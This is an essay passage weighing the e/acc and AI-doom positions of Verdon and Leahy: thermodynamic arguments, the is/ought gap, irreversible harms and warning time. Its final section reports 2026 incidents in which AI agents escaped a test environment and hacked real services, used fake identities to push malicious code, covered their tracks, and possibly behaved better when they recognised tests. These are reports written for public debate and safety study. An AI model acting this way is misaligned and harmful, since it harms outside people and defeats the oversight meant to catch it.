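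The LessWrong critique accepts England's mathematics but finds that it predicts almost nothing at this scale. The equation applies only to a system with a heat bath and an outside source of energy that can do work. The earth has both, because sunlight arrives and heat escapes into space. The universe as a whole has no known outside source of energy, so we can't use the equation to infer what "the universe" favours.

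The equation doesn't help much with planets either. A tree eventually gives off all the sunlight it absorbs as heat, but so does bare soil. Mercury is smaller than the earth but closer to the sun, so it receives and gives off roughly as much solar energy in total, and nothing lives there. Life can change how much light a surface absorbs, as when a forest covers paler sand. But a lifeless ocean is darker than either, so dissipation still gives life no general advantage. A planet's chemistry decides whether it has life, and scientists would have to study that anyway.

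We can also learn little about timing from thermodynamics. We can use it to work out which way a reaction will go, but we need kinetics, the study of rates, to work out how fast. Fossil fuels would form again over many millions of years, which is too slow to help anyone running out of them now. England's equation does account for time, since its probabilities are for a fixed period, but nobody can calculate its reversal term for a planet. The argument about AI is mostly about the next few decades, and almost anything could happen in them without contradicting a tendency that may take billions of years to appear.

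Verdon asked doomers for a good probability for every step leading to doom. He hasn't estimated all four terms for both a thriving civilisation and a dead planet, which he would have to do to show that physics favours the civilisation.

### Compatible with human extinction

If machines replaced humanity, covered the earth with power stations and set off for other stars, they would capture far more free energy than we do and produce far more entropy. Step 5 of the argument would then have come true, and the same outcome would also be AI doom.

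Verdon and bayeslord come close to accepting this, since they don't insist on a human future. They write that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had been scared of branching into something new. That is true, but it gives the new species a reason to be pleased, and this time we might not be the new species.

Verdon and bayeslord do rule out one bad outcome, a future of "zombie" intelligences that are clever but not conscious. They think nobody needs to worry about these because they would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. They offer no calculation to support this, and none of the four terms in England's equation involves consciousness. According to the LessWrong critique, by contrast, nothing guarantees that the best replicator will be us rather than a mindless machine that turns everything into paperclips. Even if Verdon and bayeslord are right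 about zombies, conscious machines could still replace people.

The thermodynamic argument is therefore not evidence against AI doom. Verdon may be right that people will merge with AI rather than lose to it, but he needs another reason to think so.

### The false vacuum, and growth against value

In the debate on Machine Learning Street Talk, Leahy and Verdon spent about half an hour on the false vacuum, growth versus value, and "is" versus "ought". Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, we live in a "false vacuum", like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill. A large enough disturbance could in theory knock a small region into a lower-energy state. That region would expand at nearly the speed of light, releasing an enormous amount of energy and destroying everything it reached.

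Verdon had said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, not entropy. Leahy asked whether e/acc should then want to collapse the false vacuum.

Some listeners thought this was an unfair trick. One called it bad faith and complained that Leahy gets opponents to state their goal and then pushes it to an absurd extreme. Normally, when people say they value something, we assume they value other things too and would make exceptions. Another listener, who thought Leahy had debated badly overall, defended this question. Verdon had said an exact law supported him, and the ratio in the Crooks theorem is exponential in the entropy produced, with no term for reasonable exceptions.

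The defence is fair about Verdon's rhetoric, but the theorem doesn't imply that anyone should want entropy, with or without exceptions. The question is a test of the goal Verdon drew from the physics. Changing that goal to "maximizing the rate of free energy dissipation", as one suggested repair would, hardly helps, because a collapsing vacuum would be about as fast as anything could be. A better reply is that free energy means energy available for work, and nobody could put the energy of a collapsing vacuum to work. But anyone who gives that reply cares whether someone is left to use the energy, and what they use it for.

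The same problem arises without exotic physics. According to the LessWrong critique, dropping nutrients into a black hole always produces more entropy than feeding them to bacteria, however long the bacteria multiply. If entropy were the goal, we should seek out a black hole and enter it. The critique also likens judging a civilisation by its entropy to judging a chef's meal by the excrement it becomes.

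Growth is a more attractive goal than entropy, but it has a similar weakness, since a tumour grows until it kills its host. Verdon conceded in the debate that free energy and growth were not the only things he valued for their own sake. That position is sensible, and it makes e/acc an ordinary view about what is worth having, which people can accept or reject without knowing any physics.

David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. Step 6 of the e/acc argument does this. For most of history a large share of children died before they grew up, and nobody now thinks we should have accepted those deaths because they were natural. A commenter on the founders' notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

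If the universe's preference were as strong as a law like gravity, nobody would need to join a movement to support it. Verdon could reply that a trend may be real and still fail in particular places, so effort matters. He told Fridman something close to this, saying of the better future that "we can make it so". But if people can make it so, they can also choose something else, and the trend is no guide to which they should choose.

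Verdon could fill the gap between "is" and "ought" by adding the premise that more life and intelligence would be good. Many doomers would agree, and they want to slow AI down because they think it might leave the universe with less of what they value. Verdon also argues, more practically, that a society that stops growing will start fighting over what it has. Facts can properly bear on what we ought to do in this way, by showing what a choice would lead to. But historians and economists would have to work out whether stagnant societies do fight more, because that can't be derived from the Crooks theorem.

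## Whether evidence of catastrophe would come too late

If physics can't tell us whether advanced AI will be good for people, the obvious way to find out is to build it. Leahy thinks that experiment could be disastrous, because the first conclusive evidence of a catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. If so, AI doom is unfalsifiable in practice.

### The cases Leahy put to Verdon

Leahy made the point mostly by example. His debate with Verdon on Machine Learning Street Talk opened with fifteen minutes on whether any technology should be banned. A listener who leaned towards e/acc complained in *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* that Verdon kept dodging direct questions, but said he eventually accepted that banning some technologies might be right. After that concession, they could disagree only about which technologies are dangerous enough to ban and how much evidence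 a ban requires.

They spent the next eight minutes on leaded petrol. In 1921 engineers at General Motors discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. People had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and several workers who made the additive died in 1924. A US government panel nevertheless found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, which the industry then largely paid for. America banned leaded petrol for ordinary cars in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021.

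This history counts against relying on the market, because drivers got smoother engines while everyone else breathed the lead, and governments had to stop it. But the early evidence was good and people failed to act on it, so this isn't quite a case of evidence coming too late. Many children suffered permanent harm, though humanity survived the mistake and corrected it.

The example of dangerous aliens, the subject of another chapter, fits the argument better. If a hostile fleet were on its way, the first clear evidence might be its arrival. But people who feared such a fleet might want to develop better technology as fast as they could, so the example doesn't favour caution over growth.

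The conversation then turned to how much risk is tolerable. A skydiver can accept a fairly high risk of death because the danger is mostly to the skydiver. A company that builds a dangerous AI takes the risk for everyone, including people who will never use it.

Later they spent more than nine minutes on open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet, an awkward subject for Verdon, who wants AI to be open source. The comparison is imperfect because anyone with the plans for an F-16 would still need a factory, special alloys and a trained pilot, whereas a downloaded AI model needs only computers to run. Publishing a dangerous model could therefore be worse than publishing the plans for a jet, and its developer could never recall the copies. Verdon could answer that keeping the designs secret leaves fighter jets in the hands of governments, which he worries about most.

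Whether wide access is safe also depends on whether a technology helps defenders more, as door locks do, or attackers more, as nerve gas does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present in computer security as a "defender's window", a period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. Verdon could take this as a reason to give defenders the best AI now, though Leahy could point out that nobody knows when that advantage will end.

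### The argument in premises

Leahy's examples suggest an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms are irreversible, so nobody can learn from them and do better next time.
2. The clearest evidence that such a harm will happen is the harm itself.
3. Preventing it takes time.
4. People who want to prevent it must therefore sometimes act on weaker evidence.

The conclusion is modest. It leaves open how weak the evidence may be, and whether AI is one of the cases.

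The second premise needs the most care, because clear evidence can come from theory. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't safely test this, but they could calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than it gained it, so the fire would go out. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI more capable than people would do. The lack of one makes Leahy's premise more plausible for AI than for the bomb, but also makes it harder for him to show that the danger is large.

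Leahy defended the third premise at more length in *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. He was discussing *The Compendium*, an introduction to AI risk that he and four colleagues wrote for people without a technical background. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Leahy said that the companies trying to build it are in a race that none of them can stop alone, because if one drops out, another that cares less about the risk will take its place. He thought the head of such a company should ask the president, the United Nations and the newspapers for help in stopping everyone at once, which would take much longer than switching off a computer.

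Leahy also compared calls for more AI evaluations to the tobacco industry's old calls for more studies of lung cancer. He thinks the companies are "stalling for time". The podcast's host objected that cigarette makers wanted only money, while some people at AI companies want to create a beautiful world. Leahy agreed, and said the race makes no sense in purely economic terms.

The tobacco comparison has a more serious weakness. By 1950 researchers had found much higher rates of smoking among lung cancer patients than among other people, so the industry was asking for evidence that largely existed already. Doomers have no comparable data on deaths from runaway AI. The comparison gives us a reason to distrust companies that ask for delay, but we still have to judge the evidence about AI itself.

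### How much warning there might be

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the speed of a danger matters. Suppose a danger keeps doubling, nobody can stop it once it passes a critical size, and people first notice it at 1% of that size. It will reach the critical size after about 6.6 more doublings (log₂ 100). That gives people over three years to respond if each doubling takes six months, but less than seven weeks if each takes a week.

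Better detection adds little warning time when the danger grows quickly. If people notice the danger when it is ten times smaller, they have another 3.3 doublings in which to respond, which is about 20 months in the slow case but only about three weeks in the fast one. A government that needed a year to respond would have to notice the fast danger when it was less than a quadrillionth of its critical size.

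Nobody has shown that any danger from AI doubles every week, or that it would grow so steadily. Someone who expects slow growth can accept all of Leahy's premises and still think there will be time to respond once the evidence is better. To show that action is urgent, Leahy also needs evidence that the danger would grow quickly.

### Verdon's answer

Verdon thinks regulators are at least as likely to make a terrible mistake as the people they regulate, and that a society with many competing systems will correct its mistakes better. This is where he uses Fisher's theorem. In a simple form, it is

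Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w is fitness, meaning how many copies of itself each type leaves in the next generation, w̄ is the average, and Δw̄ is how much selection raises that average in one generation.

Suppose half the firms in an industry stay the same size each year, so that w = 1, and the other half grow by 20%, so that w = 1.2. The average is 1.1 and the variance is 0.01. The faster firms make up a larger share of the industry the following year, so the average rises to about 1.109. If the two groups had values of 0.9 and 1.3 instead, the average would still start at 1.1 but would rise to about 1.136. The variance and the improvement would both be four times as large. If a regulator made all the firms alike, the variance would be zero and selection could not raise the average.

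The arithmetic is right, but "fitness" here means only growth. A refiner that sold leaded petrol was fit in this sense, because its product was cheap and worked well. Fisher was also describing genes, which offspring inherit fairly reliably, whereas firms copy each other's practices badly and lobby to change the rules. Verdon can still argue that a variety of firms gives people more chances to discover a good design, provided that customers, courts or someone else penalizes bad ones.

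His second point compares AI to companies, which are cleverer than any one person but which competitors, customers and laws mostly keep in line. This is a useful answer to anyone who thinks greater intelligence automatically means control. But companies are made of people, who can refuse orders, talk to journalists or go to prison. Someone with enough computers could also copy an AI a million times overnight, which a company can't do with its best employee.

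Companies have also escaped control before. The East India Company had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took over in 1858. Leahy's examples of tobacco and leaded petrol concern companies too, and he thinks they show how badly society handles powerful organisations. The record partly supports both men, since society eventually restrained these companies, but only after they had done great harm.

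Verdon's third point, his fear of concentrated power, is the most serious. If the people enforcing a worldwide ban on dangerous AI became tyrants, no rival would be strong enough to remove them. Like an AI catastrophe, this harm could be irreversible, and the clearest evidence of it would come too late. Leahy's premises therefore apply to a world AI authority as well as to AI, so we can't use them to decide which to fear more.

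Leahy's position on who should decide is closer to Verdon's than this suggests. He said on the podcast that it would be "extremely presumptuous" for him to choose for everyone whether humanity ever builds AGI, and he wants democracies to decide. But even a democratic ban would need enforcement in every country able to build AGI, including those that are not democracies. Much regulation falls far short of a world government, though. Requiring laboratories to report accidents, for instance, wouldn't give anyone the power Verdon fears.

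### Selection needs survivors

Verdon's argument from variety works best when a failure hurts only the thing that failed. If a hundred restaurants each have a 1% chance of closing this year, we should expect about one to close, and the others can learn from it. But if a hundred independent trials of a new technology each have a 1% chance of ruining everyone, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. More trials would raise that chance, and if ruin came, there would be no survivors for selection to favour.

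This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same. If people learned enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed about 2%, however many trials they ran. Air travel became safe in roughly this way, because investigators worked out why planes crashed and airlines changed what they did. The airlines competed, but public agencies carried out many of the investigations and required airlines to apply the lessons.

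Much therefore depends on whether small AI failures teach us how to prevent large ones. Verdon has good reason to expect that they will when small and large failures have the same causes. Leahy could reply that an AI able to overpower its developers would fail differently from one that couldn't, so the weaker system's good behaviour might mislead us about the stronger one. Neither can settle this with Fisher's theorem, because it applies only while the population still exists.

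### What would stop Leahy from banning everything?

Leahy's argument could count against almost any invention. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that swallowed the earth. That would have been irreversible, and the clearest evidence would have come too late. But physicists had a good answer to this fear, because cosmic rays had been hitting the earth with even more energy for billions of years without destroying it. Leahy can treat AI differently only if there is a plausible way for it to cause catastrophe, some evidence that the parts of that mechanism are real, and no reassurance as good as the one from cosmic rays.

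He also has to count the harm done by waiting. If AI would have helped researchers cure a disease five years earlier, the deaths from it during those years are irreversible too, although humanity could recover from the delay and could not recover from extinction. That difference justifies extra caution, but not accepting any amount of harm to avoid even a tiny risk.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the long LessWrong commentary on the debate, thought Verdon had asked Leahy excellent questions, many of which lack good answers. This praise is more telling because Mowshowitz shares Leahy's concern about AI. He called Leahy's position consistent but relatively extreme. He also thought all three of them had remarkably similar ideas about how the world works, with a few differences that lead to very different decisions.

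Mowshowitz was much less impressed by what happened after the debate. Leahy had said during the debate that society needs to limit competition, and that states ultimately back such limits with force. On Twitter, Verdon treated this as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had made a tactical mistake by raising the subject, but called the accusation nonsense because Leahy was only describing how laws work.

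It is harder to say what would change Leahy's mind. He opposes letting any private company build AGI "in the foreseeable future", which implies that the answer might change. But he would leave the decision to voters, who would still need to know what evidence to ask for. He also told the podcast that he learns nothing when the head of an oil company dismisses climate change, because nobody who worried about it would have got the job, and he thinks AI companies select their staff similarly. This is a fair reason to discount their reassurances, but also some of the alarm at Conjecture, since people who think AI is safe are unlikely to found a company to make it safer.

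A record of successful predictions ought to reassure Leahy. Suppose developers said in advance how often each new model would break its instructions in realistic work, and they were right for ten models in a row, each much more capable than the last. That wouldn't prove the eleventh safe, but if it had no effect on Leahy's estimate of the danger, Verdon's supporters could fairly say that nothing could reassure him.

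### What happened in 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 gave both sides real cases instead of hypothetical ones. In one, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test their hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this incident and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in the company's forthcoming model Astra as evidence of growing risk.

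The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It had asked AI agents to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those, about a fifth of its 43 runs.

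In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Another agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

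The timing bears on Leahy's third premise. The agents' unauthorised actions began on 25 July, but staff noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and then stopped every run within an hour. AISI, whose job is to watch for such dangers, admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

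The test was partly to blame, because in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without breaking the rules. But some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. They may have thought the people were part of the simulation. AISI (2026) investigated how far alignment failures had contributed, and the technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes reruns in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

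Leahy's supporters can point out that the agents deceived people without being asked to, and that the testers hadn't expected anything so severe. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more persuasive agent might have got its code approved.

Verdon's supporters have a reasonable case too. A government institute created the conditions for the attack, and an independent volunteer project caught the malicious code. Nobody was hurt, and the institute published its mistakes so that others could avoid them. This is how people are supposed to learn from small failures. The incident also counts against Leahy's suspicion of evaluations, because an evaluation revealed the behaviour.

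OpenAI's response also supports both sides. The company paused some training for two weeks without waiting for a law. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the most advanced models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out plans to train these models offline and to stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Verdon could call this self-correction. Leahy could reply that it came after the break-in, and that a 35-second stop helps only once someone knows there is a reason to order it. OpenAI also acknowledged in the September document that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

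The incidents are a long way from AI doom. The AISI agents were trying to finish an assigned task, and none of them attacked AISI's own systems or tried to break out of its sealed test environment. We can't work out the chance of human extinction from ten runs under unusual conditions. But nobody can now say that the fear of AI deceiving people to reach a goal comes only from science fiction. People who thought such behaviour very unlikely should raise their estimate of the danger more than people who already expected it.

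Later models might show a trend, but the first results are hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better in tests, and according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training may have worked, or the models may have been more aware that they were being tested. To find out, researchers would need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work, and these become harder to design as models get better at noticing the difference.
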